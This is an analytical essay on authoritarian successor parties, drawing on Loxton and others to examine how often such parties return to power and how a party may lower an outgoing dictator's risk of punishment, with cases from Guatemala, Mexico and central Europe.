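# Authoritarian successor parties as a way for outgoing rulers to keep influence

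## What an authoritarian successor party is and how common such parties are

An authoritarian successor party is a party that grows out of a dictatorship and competes in elections after the country becomes a democracy. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) is a well-known example. It held power for 71 years, and its critics long accused it of ruling through corruption and patronage. Voters removed it in 2000 and returned it to power in 2012. Its candidate, Enrique Peña Nieto, won the presidency with about 38 percent of the vote, against 31 percent for the runner-up and 25 percent for the governing party's candidate, according to the Associated Press' *Mexico Returns Former Ruling Party to Power* (2012).

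### The definition and its limits

Scholars used to study these parties one region at a time and under many names, such as "ex-communist parties" in eastern Europe. James Loxton, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, grouped them under one term. His *Authoritarian Successor Parties* (2015) defines them as parties that "emerge from authoritarian regimes" and compete for votes "after a transition to democracy". His longer paper, *Authoritarian Successor Parties Worldwide* (2016), explains what the definition includes and excludes.

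The words "after a transition to democracy" exclude the ruling parties of dictatorships that still exist, including those that let opponents run. The PRI was an authoritarian ruling party until 2000 and became a successor party only then. When Loxton wrote, Malaysia's UMNO and Zimbabwe's ZANU-PF both faced real opponents at the polls, but neither qualified, because the competition was skewed in its favour. A party that can use coercion, fraud and state money to win does not have to be popular, so its victories are weak evidence of how it would do without those tools, which is what a ruler thinking of leaving needs to know.

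The condition still applies after a party returns to office. If the party wins a free election and then leads the country back into dictatorship, Loxton stops treating it as a successor party. Nicaragua's Sandinistas, who had ruled from 1979 to 1990, regained the presidency in the 2006 election, and their government later stacked the electoral council and engaged in fraud. The 2006 victory counts as a democratic return, but victories won by fraud would not.

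A party can "emerge from" a dictatorship in two ways. The first is as a *former ruling party*, which was the official party of the regime. Taiwan's Kuomintang (KMT) ran a one-party state, lost the presidency in 2000 and won it back in 2008. Poland's communists lost power in 1989–90, renamed themselves Social Democracy of the Republic of Poland, and were governing again by the mid-1990s.

A *reactive successor party* is a new party that senior figures of the regime create when they see democracy coming, or soon after it has arrived. In Spain, Manuel Fraga and other former ministers of the dictator Francisco Franco set up the People's Alliance in 1976. The party, by then called the People's Party, first won a national election in 1996. In Ghana, the dictator Jerry Rawlings created the National Democratic Congress in 1992, after pressure had forced him to begin a move to multiparty elections.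 It lost power in 2000, won it back in 2008 and kept it in 2012.

For a party to count, Loxton requires its founders to have been heads of state, ministers or key members of the security apparatus. A looser rule would include almost every party in a country that had a long dictatorship, because such a regime implicates much of the population in some way. Guatemala's National Advancement Party does not count because its founder had served the military government as head of the state tourism institute, which was not a senior enough post. Portugal's Social Democratic Party does not count either. Several of its founders had sat in parliament under the dictatorship, but none had been a minister or a security chief.

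The definition includes both parties that apologise for the old regime and parties that celebrate it. In an earlier study of eastern Europe, Anna Grzymala-Busse used a narrower definition, which covered only parties that formally descended from communist parties and openly claimed the succession. That suits a study of one region, but it would exclude every party that hides its ancestry, and Loxton wanted a term that could apply across regions. Nostalgia for a dictatorship is not enough for a party to qualify. In an interview with Gultasli, *Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties*, Loxton distinguished successor parties from "authoritarian nostalgia parties", which build their appeal on a past regime but need not descend from it, and which often appear decades after it ended.

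### How often voters bring them back

To find out how common successor parties are, Loxton began with a list of dictatorships and their end dates by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which covers countries with at least a million inhabitants in 2009. Loxton included every country coded in the list as becoming democratic between 1974 and 2010, part of the third wave of democratisation, even if its democracy later collapsed. Leaving out the collapsed democracies would have hidden cases where a returning party destroyed the system. Six countries, including Russia, were excluded because their democracies broke down before they could hold a free national election after the year of the transition, which left 65 countries.

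A successor party was "prominent" if it won at least 10 percent in one national election after the transition. By that measure, 47 of the 65 countries, or 72 percent, had one. Loxton found that successor parties won the presidency or the prime minister's office in an election after the transition year in 36 countries, which is 55 percent of the total and about three-quarters of those with a prominent successor party.

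Ten percent once is a low bar. The top office is a high one, and several countries fall just short of it or fail on a technical rule:

| Country | What happened | Loxton's score |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Golkar, the old ruling party, held cabinet posts in several democratic governments but never won the presidency | Prominent party, not returned |
| Slovakia | The former communists joined a coalition government in 1998 but never held the prime minister's office | Prominent party, not returned |
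| Brazil | José Sarney, who had founded a party of defectors from the military regime, became president in 1985 when the president-elect fell ill; the party never won the office afterwards | Prominent party, not returned |
| Republic of Congo | The old ruling party regained power through the civil war of 1997 | Prominent party, not returned |
| Benin | The former dictator Mathieu Kérékou won the presidency in 1996 as an independent; his old party had collapsed | No prominent party |
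| Honduras | The National Party was a partner in military rule from 1963 to 1971, but it was older than the regime and never served ten years as its ruling party | No prominent party |

The reasoning behind these choices is mostly sensible. In a parliament with many parties, a junior partner can get into the cabinet with very few votes, so Loxton did not treat Golkar's ministries as a return to power. Sarney took office through an indirect election in the year of the transition, and had run as vice-president to an opposition candidate. Loxton also left two kinds of party off the list altogether. He excluded parties that former officials founded more than one election cycle after the transition, on the assumption that those officials had by then made a separate political name for themselves. He also excluded parties whose founders had broken with the regime and joined the opposition before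 it fell, because voters had probably forgiven them.

Other counting choices raise the figure. "Returned to power" includes parties that never left it. Montenegro's former communists are among the 36, although at the time of the count they had won every election since independence in 2006. The count also includes Turkey's Motherland Party, which Loxton calls a borderline case because its founder's link to the dictatorship was a period as deputy prime minister under the military. It counts Sri Lanka and Ukraine too, where the party won the prime minister's office but not the presidency.

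Counting cabinet posts would add Indonesia, Slovakia and Brazil, raising the total to 39 countries, or 60 percent. Removing Montenegro and Turkey instead would leave 34, or 52 percent, and also removing Sri Lanka and Ukraine would leave 32, just under half. "More than half" therefore depends on some close calls, but "about half" holds however they are decided. The figure of 47 depends less on such decisions. Its doubtful cases are Turkey and the Philippines, where the Marcos party qualified only through Imelda Marcos's 1992 run for president, and without them the share is still 69 percent.

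*Life after Dictatorship* (Loxton and Mainwaring 2018), the book that followed the paper, still puts the share of countries that returned such a party at over half. However, *Introducing Authoritarian Diasporas* (Loxton and Power 2021) cites the book's total as 35 countries, one fewer than in 2016.

At least one more country has joined the count since then. Loxton scored Peru as having a prominent successor party that had not returned to power. That party was Fujimorismo, the movement of Alberto Fujimori, who ruled as an autocrat from 1992 to 2000. His daughter Keiko had lost three presidential elections before she won her fourth in June 2026 with 50.135 percent, after weeks of protests and fraud accusations, according to Reuters' *Keiko Fujimori declared winner of Peru presidential race* (2026). She took office on 28 July, 26 years after the movement had lost power, according to Euronews'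 *Keiko Fujimori takes office as Peru's president* (2026). Her win brings the count to 37 countries under the 2016 rules. For a fixed list of countries, this count can only rise, because a country stays on it even if the party later loses power.

### What a count of parties leaves out

Counting parties misses former officials who scatter across several of them. This happened most clearly in Brazil, where 219 people who had held office under the military regime won seats in the first free legislative elections, in 1986, making up about 40 percent of the new Congress. Loxton and Power report that only about 15 percent of them still belonged to the regime's official party. Some 45 percent sat with the party of defectors that Sarney had founded, and about a third had moved to the party that had been the official opposition under military rule. By 1989, veterans of the official party were spread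 over twelve parties. In Kenya, the old ruling party largely collapsed after its defeat in 2002, yet virtually every major party had roots in it. Former officials of dictatorships therefore stay in politics even more often than Loxton's 72 percent suggests. These cases do not show whether scattered politicians can protect a former ruler as well as a single party could.

Loxton (2026), in *Why We Elect Former Dictators and Their Children*, found that former dictators or their children had won the top office in about one-fifth of new democracies since the mid-1970s, far below the rate for successor parties. If a dictator's successor party governs again, it will probably do so under someone else.

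The table includes only countries where the dictatorship ended, so the figures cannot show that having a party makes rulers more likely to give up power. Some of the rulers in it were forced out. An American invasion overthrew Manuel Noriega in Panama in 1989, yet his regime's party won the presidency in 1994. The count does show that a ruler can reasonably hope for a political life after dictatorship, at least for his party.

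### Why rulers who could stay might leave

That hope could matter a great deal to a ruler who is still strong enough to refuse to give up power. Dictators who step down may go to prison, lose their property and see policies that took decades to build reversed, and some have lost their lives. The *cost of exit* is everything rulers expect to lose by giving up power, including the office itself. A higher cost of exit makes staying in power more attractive.

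Their opponents can offer to spare them, but Albertus and Menaldo (2014) explain in *Dealing with Dictators* why the offer is hard to believe. While the ruler holds power, the opposition has every reason to promise not to harm him. Once he has handed power over, he can no longer make anyone keep the promise, and breaking it may be popular. Democracy also brings in new politicians who never agreed to the deal and feel even less bound by it. Albertus and Menaldo see this *commitment problem* in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi turned down appeals to leave and seek asylum, and was killed by his own people in 2011.

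A successor party gives the old rulers protection that does not depend wholly on their opponents' good faith. It can give them seats in parliament, allies in government and a chance of winning office again. The career of Efraín Ríos Montt, military dictator of Guatemala in 1982–83, shows the value and the weakness of this protection. He founded a party, sat in Congress and had immunity from prosecution as a member. He lost his seat after the party did badly in the 2011 election, and a court then convicted him of genocide, although the Constitutional Court soon overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. A party needs people to vote for it willingly, as Loxton pointed out to Gultasli, while an amnesty or a constitution written under the dictatorship can bind a new democracy whether or not its citizens like it.

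Loxton thinks the prospect of such a party can persuade rulers to leave when they could have stayed, but he labels this idea more speculative than the rest of the argument. It draws on Dan Slater and Joseph Wong, who studied Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia and concluded that ruling parties want above all to rule, and may concede free elections if they expect to do well in them. A dictator's decision depends on how much the party could save compared with what he would lose without it. People running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could face a similar difficulty if others ask them to give up control and can offer little except promises in return.

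## Estimating what the rulers would lose by leaving

A ruler who is thinking of stepping down has to compare his uncertain prospects in and out of power. The five main risks of leaving are punishment, loss of property, loss of office, reversal of his policies, and a decline in the standing of the army or party through which he ruled. These risks need separate estimates because an amnesty may cover only one of them, and because a general, a finance minister and a president's son will each fear different losses.

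### The five losses

Punishment is the easiest loss to count. Albertus and Menaldo listed the last dictator before each of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. Within a year of leaving office, 19 of them (17 percent) had suffered exile, imprisonment or death. Escribà-Folch's *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder* (2008) covers 1946 to 2000 and leaves out exile. Of the dictators who gave way to a democracy, 13.9 percent were imprisoned or put under house arrest, and the share rises to 18 percent when killings are included.

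A ruler's fate depends heavily on how he leaves office. Among national leaders of all kinds, about 8 percent of those who lost office through regular procedures faced exile, jail or death, against 80 percent of those who lost it irregularly, for example in a coup. Part of the gap is probably because people are quicker to overthrow a ruler they hate. Even so, a ruler who waits for someone to remove him takes a serious risk.

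Property means the land, companies and bank accounts of the ruler's family and friends, and the income that depends on holding power, such as state contracts and monopolies. A new government can seize the assets and cut off the income. Outsiders usually have to guess at the amounts. In *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders*, the political scientist Baturo compiled the careers of national leaders from 1960 to 2010 but found no reliable data on which of them had made a fortune in office.

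Rulers who lose office can stay in politics. Baturo counted 1,171 former leaders of democracies and dictatorships who survived their time in power. Setting aside those in exile or jail, almost half continued in politics in some capacity, and 8 percent went into business, which includes sitting on company boards. Almost one in three retired completely. A seat in parliament is worth less than a presidency but still has value, so an estimate that assumes rulers lose everything when they leave office will be too high.

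Rulers could lose their policy achievements, or what they believe are their achievements, such as a land settlement, a privatised economy or a foreign alliance. Even rulers who do not fear prison may refuse to leave if they expect their successors to undo these.

The last part of the estimate is the institution's standing. An army may lose its budget and its control over promotions, and a ruling party may lose its offices and members. Protecting the institution can also be a reason to leave. Governing tends to divide officers into factions, and Escribà-Folch cites the argument that soldiers may prefer to hand power to civilians when ruling threatens the army's unity.

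South Africa's negotiators dealt with several of these losses separately. The 1993 constitution entitled the National Party, which had ruled under apartheid, to a share in government until 1999. Minorities received a veto in local government over policies that affected them, and soldiers, police and civil servants were protected from being replaced.

### Why the other side's promise is not enough

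All such protections begin as promises, and the commitment problem weakens them over time. For a few years after the handover, the army could still take power back, which gives the new government a reason to keep its word. As officers loyal to the old rulers retire and the government appoints its own, a coup becomes less likely and that reason weakens.

By then elections have also brought in newcomers who never signed the deal, and some may have campaigned against it. Judges and prosecutors change too. A ruler who foresees this will discount the promise when he hears it, even if the people making it are honest, and both sides may lose a bargain they would both have preferred to a fight.

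Escribà-Folch modelled the choice as a simple game. The opposition can pardon the fallen ruler, kill him or put him on trial, and a ruler who faces trial can accept it, flee or fight. The outcome depends on his chances of winning a fight and of finding a country that will take him in. A ruler with very little strength left goes on trial, while a very strong one gets a pardon because the opposition does not want to risk a fight. A ruler in between is in the most danger. He is too strong for the opposition to try him safely but too weak to force a pardon, so it may prefer to kill him.

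In the same game, the opposition would rather pardon the ruler for now than let him escape abroad, partly because it hopes to prosecute him once democracy is secure. Such a pardon protects him only while he is strong enough to enforce it, so he needs a source of strength that will outlast his control of the army.

Barbara Geddes, whose list of dictatorships Loxton later used, reviewed twenty years of research in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) and found strong evidence for very few general claims about transitions. According to Albertus and Menaldo, she argued that pacts and constitutions cannot explain why most rulers left, because nobody can enforce them once democracy has arrived.

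Albertus and Menaldo replied that some constitutions are self-enforcing. Repealing one takes a broad coalition, which may be too hard to assemble. A written clause also helps soldiers and former officials coordinate on when to resist. A government that ignores one clause gives other groups reason to worry about the clauses that protect them. The old elite can also use early advantages, such as favourable district boundaries, to build new ones. One of their examples is Chile's holdover constitution, which reserved Senate seats for figures from the dictatorship.

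These are good reasons to think that breaking a deal can harm those who break it. These reasons are much weaker where the old elite has scattered and nobody is left to organise the resistance.

### What a party adds to a promise

A party can do that organising, most directly through its votes in parliament. After the fall of communism in Bulgaria, the authorities charged the former communist leader Andrei Lukanov with corruption. His party held only 44 percent of the seats, but according to Albertus and Menaldo it made the government drop the charges. A smaller bloc may be enough elsewhere. If an amnesty is written into the constitution and amendments need a two-thirds majority, just over a third of the seats will preserve the amnesty.

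A party that might win the next election also gives its opponents a reason for restraint. A minister considering a trial of the old rulers has to consider that their party may be appointing the prosecutors in five years. The prospect of office matters to the rulers too. Baturo argues that leaders who can foresee a later career find it easier to leave.

The party also gives the former rulers allies who have their own reasons to defend the deal. Its deputies, mayors and donors would lose their positions or influence if the deal collapsed, and new governments often need the deputies' votes. Fernando Collor, who won Brazil's presidency in 1989, soon ran short of support in Congress. In October 1990 he made Jarbas Passarinho his justice minister to win over legislators from the old regime. Passarinho had been a minister under the military dictatorship and had led the work on its amnesty law.

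Wright and Escribà-Folch (2012), in *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, argue that parties make democratisation more likely because they help protect the old elite's interests afterwards. But the ruler and his allies do not have identical interests. A party courting centrist voters may decide that its founder does it more harm than good, and let him stand trial. Any estimate of what a party would protect therefore has to consider the ruler and his allies separately.

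### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a dictator values staying in power at 100 and being overthrown and punished at −200. He thinks he has a 60 percent chance of staying in power. If he steps down without a successor party, he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the new government will punish him, which he also values at −200. Otherwise he expects a quiet retirement, which he values at 20.

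With a party, the ruler sees a 40 percent chance of returning to office, which he values at 60. If the party loses, its seats and allies still cut his chance of punishment to 10 percent.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, no party | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) | −20 |
| Leave, no party | 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 20 | −68 |
| Leave, with a party | 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × [0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 20] | 22.8 |
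| Leave, with a party that never wins office | 0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 20 | −2 |
| Stay, with a party that raises the chance of survival to 80 percent | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200) | 40 |

Without a party, the ruler stays because leaving is worse, even though staying is also a bad option. He faces a 40 percent risk of punishment either way, so its severity does not affect his choice. Staying is still ahead by 48 points if the penalty is halved or doubled. An offer of lighter sentences would persuade him to leave only if it applied to rulers who left voluntarily and not to those who were overthrown.

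The party makes the ruler willing to leave mainly by lowering his risk of punishment. With the party, his overall chance of being punished after leaving is 6 percent, compared with 40 percent if he stays. Protection alone accounts for 66 of the roughly 91 points that the party adds to the value of leaving.

A party that never wins office can therefore still give this ruler sufficient reason to leave, if it reliably keeps the risk of punishment low enough. If *p* is the chance of punishment, leaving with such a party is worth 20 − 220*p*, which exceeds −20 whenever *p* is below 40/220, or about 18 percent.

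The same party may also help him to stay, because a ruling party hands out jobs, watches for plots and brings supporters onto the streets. If it raises his chance of survival to 80 percent, staying is worth 40 and he has no reason to leave. With these numbers, a ruler with a party prefers to leave if his chance of survival is below about 74 percent, while a ruler without one prefers to leave only if it is below 44 percent. So a party makes him willing to leave at a higher chance of survival, but it may also raise that chance so much that he prefers to stay.

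Real estimates are much rougher than this, and the example assumes the handover is safe. Albertus and Menaldo list several ways it can go wrong. A caretaker government may break the deal. Lower-ranking members of the regime may stage a coup to stop the transition and punish the ruler for attempting it. The first concessions may bring out crowds demanding more than he is willing to give. The example also leaves out time, and a trial thirty years away will worry a ruler of 50 more than a ruler of 80.

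### How former rulers have fared

To see whether legal protection works, Albertus and Menaldo divided their 113 transitions by whether the new democracy kept a holdover constitution, meaning one written under the dictatorship. Of the 54 last dictators who left such a constitution behind, five were punished, or about 9 percent. Of the 59 who left none, 14 were punished, or about 24 percent. (They print these figures as 4 and 12 percent because they divide by all 113 cases.) The invented ruler's 18 percent threshold happens to fall between the two rates, so he would leave power only with a holdover constitution.

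In their statistical models, the difference was 15 percentage points before any adjustment and 19 points after they adjusted for each country's record in international conflicts. It also held when they added every dictator who held power in the last year before the transition.

A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to keep himself out of prison, so the constitution might only be a sign of his strength. To address this, Albertus and Menaldo predicted which democracies would inherit such a constitution from two conditions that help a dictator impose one, a long-established state and an effective legislature. The predicted constitutions were still associated with less punishment.

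The method works only if old states and effective legislatures protect former rulers in no other way. This assumption is hard to accept fully, because an old state may have steadier courts and a working legislature may leave behind a better-organised party. The result held after controlling for political instability, which partly answers this doubt.

Some of the protection from holdover constitutions may come through parties. These constitutions were associated with a 22 percent higher probability of proportional representation, which lets smaller parties into parliament, and a 15 percent higher probability of a right-wing government. Personalist dictators, who rule through their own circle more than through an organisation, were also punished more often than military or single-party rulers.

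Albertus and Menaldo put exile in the same category as prison and death, which may overstate how bad it is. In *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022) followed 91 leaders who went abroad after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014. Fifty-three of them, or 58 percent, went home, after more than six years on average. Of those who returned, 58 percent held public office again and 19 percent became head of state again. Only about a third of the exiles faced prosecution at home, and a quarter kept leading their parties from abroad.

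*Life after exile*, by the same researchers (Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, 2025), later reported that most exiled leaders return home and resume power. In the 2022 figures, most of those who returned did resume power, but about a third of all 91 exiled leaders held public office again.

Their list also includes elected leaders whom coups had removed, such as Makarios of Cyprus, who was back as president within five months. A dictator who flees a revolution is likely to be treated worse if he returns. A Tunisian court gave Zine El Abidine Ben Ali a life sentence while he was in Saudi Arabia, and he died there in 2019.

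Exile has also become less dependable as international prosecutions have spread. Fewer oppressive leaders now escape to a comfortable retirement, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice*. Some still do, such as Syria's former dictator, Bashar al-Assad, who reportedly enjoys fine dining and luxury shopping in Moscow (Good Authority, *Is exile a dead end*, 2026). A ruler without such a foreign protector has more need of a party at home.

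### Who else in the regime benefits

The people below the ruler also have to accept the handover, and most of them never return to high office. WhoGov, a dataset drawn from the CIA's directories of foreign governments, covers 12,949 people who held cabinet-level posts in 68 dictatorships that became democratic between 1966 and 2020. Only 1,017 of them, or 7.8 percent, later served as ministers, prime ministers or presidents under democracy. Yet former members of dictatorships' cabinets held such posts in more than 55 percent of the years these countries spent as new democracies.

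Seniority helped most. Full ministers and members of a junta or politburo were 7.5 percentage points more likely to return than junior figures such as deputy ministers. Experience in finance, foreign affairs or the interior ministry added about one point. Long service slightly reduced the chance of returning, possibly because the public recognised long-serving officials too easily.

The advantage of seniority disappeared for people who had run defence or security. Returning to cabinet is not the same as being safe, and many of the 92 percent who did not return may have lived undisturbed. But the pattern makes a handover harder to plan, because the officials who ran the repression often have the most to fear from a court and the most power to stop the transition. A political career is a less promising reward for them than for a civilian minister of the same rank.

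### Ríos Montt's seat in Congress

Albertus and Menaldo recorded what happened to each ruler only in the first year after he left, so that his later conduct would not affect the result. Rulers, however, also have to consider what could happen after that year. General Óscar Mejía Víctores, Guatemala's last military ruler, left office in 1986 with a holdover constitution and an amnesty law that he had introduced. They recorded him as unpunished, but in 2011 the authorities arrested him over atrocities committed in the early 1980s, and only his poor health spared him a trial.

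Efraín Ríos Montt, the general whom Óscar Mejía Víctores overthrew in 1983, stayed out of court for longer because he had a seat in Congress. His case helps show how much a seat is worth to a ruler after leaving power, but not whether having a party persuades rulers to leave, since he was forced out.

Ríos Montt founded the Guatemalan Republican Front (FRG) in 1989. He was president of Congress from 2000 to 2004, according to International Justice Monitor's *Efrain Rios Montt & Mauricio Rodriguez Sanchez* (2014). In 2001 human rights lawyers and a Guatemalan campaign group asked prosecutors to investigate the commanders responsible for the massacres of 1982 and 1983, but Ríos Montt had immunity as a member of Congress. He ran for president in 2003, lost, and was out of Congress for the next four years.

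During that gap, a Spanish judge issued a warrant for Ríos Montt's arrest. Weeks later, in January 2007, he announced that he would run for Congress again. The Tico Times' *Former Dictator Eyes Congressional Bid* (2007) pointed out that Guatemalan law gave immunity to candidates as well as members, so he would be protected from the start of the campaign. He denied that this was his reason for running, and he won the seat.

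Immunity protected Ríos Montt for four more years. By the end of 2011 the authorities had arrested the men who had been his defence minister (Mejía Víctores), army chief of staff and head of military intelligence when he ruled the country, but they had not charged him. His immunity ended on 14 January 2012, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *In Guatemala, Long-Awaited Step towards Accountability as Former Dictator Faces Genocide Charges* (2012). A court indicted him for genocide twelve days later.

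His immunity had ended with his seat, so his lawyers turned to the 1986 amnesty. Within weeks, a judge ruled that the amnesty could not cover genocide because Guatemala had signed an international treaty against genocide long before, as UN News' *Guatemala* (2012) reported. The Constitutional Court rejected an appeal over the amnesty the following year.

Judicial inaction and the complicity of the elite protected him as well as his seat did, according to NACLA Report on the Americas (2012). No Guatemalan court had charged him during his four years outside Congress. By 2012, however, Claudia Paz y Paz was attorney general and was pursuing the gravest crimes of the war, and Guatemala had set up special courts for high-risk cases. She and the new judges fit the description of officials who had no part in the original bargain.

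Ríos Montt still had powerful allies when he no longer held his seat. The trial court sentenced him to 80 years in May 2013, but less than two weeks later the Constitutional Court annulled the last month of proceedings by three votes to two. The country's most influential business federation had lobbied hard for that outcome, according to Mother Jones' *Conviction of Genocidal Dictator Efrain Rios Montt Overturned by Guatemala’s Highest Court* (2013). He died in April 2018, aged 91, while facing a retrial.

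Another retired Guatemalan officer, Edgar Justino Ovalle, benefited from a seat in Congress. International Justice Monitor's *Congressman Ovalle and the CREOMPAZ Case* reported that he escaped arrest in January 2016, when the authorities arrested 14 senior officers in the same case over forced disappearances during the war. He had helped found a party with other officers in 2004, and its voters had elected him to Congress four months before the arrests.

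## Judging whether the party could win votes, and when to leave

A seat in parliament protects a former ruler only while enough people vote for his party. Ríos Montt lost his immunity after a single bad election. A ruler who plans to rely on a party therefore needs to know how it would do once he can no longer rig the vote, and whether its chances would be better now or in five years.

### What the party would inherit

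Loxton uses the term *authoritarian inheritance* for the resources a successor party takes over from the dictatorship. He lists five: a brand, a local organisation, patronage networks, money and cohesion.

A party has a brand when voters already know it and associate it with something. New parties often fail to build one. In 2000, the year Mexico's PRI lost the presidency, 38 percent of Mexicans identified with it, more than with the two main opposition parties combined. People may support such a party because they remember economic growth or safe streets, without wanting the dictatorship back.

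A party also needs local workers to get its supporters to vote. El Salvador's military regime had built a paramilitary network called ORDEN, whose members spied on, tortured and killed its opponents. In 1981 Roberto D'Aubuisson, the regime's former deputy intelligence director, founded the party ARENA and turned this network into its national campaign organisation.

Patronage networks are made up of local notables who hand out jobs and favours and can deliver votes in return. In Ghana, the Rawlings regime had worked with the existing "big men" of each district, and many of them later mobilised voters for his party. Benin's regime had tried to replace such men with its own people. The big men became its enemies, and its party collapsed.

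A successor party can get money from businesses that trusted the old regime. South Korea's Democratic Justice Party (DJP) kept the dictatorship's close ties to big companies and could outspend its rivals, while Taiwan's KMT owned companies itself.

Loxton is less sure about cohesion, the tendency of a party's leaders to stay together after a defeat. It may come from having fought a violent conflict together, or from a leader whom nobody in the party dares to challenge. Bolivia's former dictator Hugo Banzer was such a leader and held his party, Nationalist Democratic Action, together, but it did not survive long without him.

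A ruler has to weigh all this against the party's *authoritarian baggage*, which is everything about the old regime that loses the party votes. This usually includes killings, torture, economic failure and lost wars. The juntas of Greece (1967–74) and Argentina (1976–83) had so much baggage that neither left a significant national party. But in Argentina's Tucumán province, Antonio Domingo Bussi, the general who had brutally crushed a guerrilla movement there, later won the governorship in a free election.

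Part of a regime's appeal may rest on the enemy it claims to have defeated, and that part weakens as voters who remember the enemy die. But a bad democratic government can make the dictatorship look better than it did at the time. After years of mediocre growth and a drug war that had killed tens of thousands, 43 percent of the Mexican public thought before the 2012 election that conditions had been better under the PRI. Before he leaves, a ruler can estimate how the party would do in the first election, but its chances in the third will depend heavily on how well his opponents govern, which he cannot measure in advance.

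### Four ways of dealing with the past

Loxton describes four strategies a party can use to keep its inheritance while shedding its baggage. One is to show contrition, as the Polish and Hungarian communist parties did when they changed their names, programmes and leaders and denounced the old regime's crimes.

A successor party can also play down its past. Sarney's party of defectors in Brazil broke with the military regime only in the regime's final months, but this still let it obscure where its members had come from. In 2007 it renamed itself "Democrats".

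Omar Torrijos founded Panama's Democratic Revolutionary Party in 1979, and Manuel Noriega took it over after Torrijos died. In the 1994 campaign, the party's presidential candidate put the blame on Noriega, calling him a traitor, and praised Torrijos as a hero. This strategy works only if the dictatorship falls into two distinct periods. Peru's Fujimorismo tried to blame Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief instead. That is harder to believe, because a president who knew nothing of his own intelligence chief's crimes would look incompetent.

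The last option is to embrace the past. Dési Bouterse, a former military dictator of Suriname, returned to power in 2010 and made the anniversary of his coup a national holiday. A party led by the former dictator has little choice but to take this approach, since it cannot disown its own leader.

Parties can mix these approaches, for instance by celebrating the old regime among loyal supporters and barely mentioning it to everyone else. A party with more baggage generally has more reason to distance itself from the past, though Loxton leaves open why parties with similar records choose differently.

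### Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic

The former communist parties of central Europe offer the best-known comparison between parties that showed contrition and parties that did not. Few people in 1989 expected these parties to survive, let alone thrive, Grzymala-Busse recalled in *Redeeming the Communist Past* (2002). She explained their success by their "usable pasts" and "portable skills". The Polish and Hungarian parties had carried out some reforms under communism and had dealt with the opposition, so they entered democracy with experienced politicians and a reputation for competence. They then broke publicly with the old regime and were soon back in government. The Czech communists kept their name and much of their outlook, and stayed in opposition.

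| | Poland: Democratic Left Alliance | Hungary: Socialist Party | Czech Republic: Communist Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fully free election | 12% (1991) | 11% (1990) | 13% (1990) |
| Best result | 41% (2001, with an ally) | 43% (2006) | 18.5% (2002) |
| Next election | 11% (2005) | 19% (2010) | 13% (2006) |
| Years leading the government | 1993–97, 2001–05 | 1994–98, 2002–10 | None |

The falls in the third row led Grzymala-Busse to revise her finding. In her later article *Hoist on their own petards?*, which used data on 81 countries from 1945 to 2015, she concluded that reinvented parties eventually suffer the most at the polls because of their reinvention. Stanford News' *Stanford study examines political reckoning of authoritarians in the face of crises* reports her explanation. A reinvented party attracts ambitious newcomers, many of them opportunists, and scandals follow. The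 party has asked voters to judge it on competence, so it has no other appeal when it governs badly. An orthodox party never wins as much support, but it keeps "a loyal if unhappy electorate".

Later events do not fit the revision neatly either. The Czech communists lost all their seats in 2021, which Landin noted left parliament without communists for the first time since the Nazi occupation. In 2025 they ran again in a coalition called Stačilo! ("Enough!"), which narrowly missed the threshold for seats (Plášek 2025). OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, reported that the populist billionaire Andrej Babiš had won over some of the coalition's undecided supporters in the last days of the campaign. Even protest voters who have been loyal for thirty years can leave for a stronger protest party.

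In Poland, the reinvented party survived in another form. It won 27 seats in 2011 and merged into a new party, the New Left, only in 2021, although Stanford News dates its dissolution to 2011. The New Left joined the governing coalition in 2023, and its leader, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, became speaker of the lower house in November 2025. European Pravda's *How a former communist became Polish Sejm speaker* (2025) described him as the first left-wing politician in so high a post for two decades. Hungary's Socialists fit the revised finding much better. They fielded no candidates in the 2026 election and backed the strongest challengers to the government, a decision that Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Socialists to sit out 2026 election and back strongest opposition challengers* called historic.

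A comparison of three countries cannot isolate the effect of a party's strategy. The Czech communists faced a separate social democratic party that already occupied the centre-left, so they might have struggled even if they had reformed. In *Between Milieu and Vacuum*, Kim also questions the common view that the Czech communist party was incapable of reform or electoral success.

For an outgoing ruler, when the party collapses matters more than whether it does. The reinvented parties collapsed 16 to 20 years after giving up power. By then, each had led governments for at least eight years, during the period when prosecutors and vengeful successors posed the greatest danger to the old elite. The Czech strategy preserved a party for longer but gave it no ministries. A 65-year-old ruler who fears prison would have good reason to prefer the Polish path, though a 35-year-old official planning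 a career might not.

The other negotiators have a further reason to favour contrition. In *Consequences of Authoritarian Party Exit and Reinvention for Democratic Competition* (2020), Grzymala-Busse found that party competition was healthier where the old ruling party had left office and reinvented itself. Orthodox parties that held on to power tended to stifle competition.

### Leaving after a warning but before a crisis

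A party's brand and organisation lose value if the regime collapses before anyone can use them. Loxton cites Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's finding that regimes were more likely to leave a viable successor party if they democratised without a shrinking economy or severe inflation. In *Conceding and Thriving*, Slater and Wong (2012) developed the point about timing into a theory of why some strong dictatorships give way.

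A military government leaves office when it hands over to elected civilians, but a ruling party can hold free elections, win them, and stay in power. The party takes a real risk of losing, but it can end the dictatorship without expecting to lose.

According to Slater and Wong, a ruling party risks democratic reform when three conditions hold at once. It must still be strong enough to expect to win a fair vote, usually because it can take credit for decades of growth under a capable state. It must receive a clear warning that its power has begun to decline. And its top leaders must decide that reform would keep the party in power longer than repression. They do not need to persuade most of the party, because a few leaders make the decisions in strong ruling parties.

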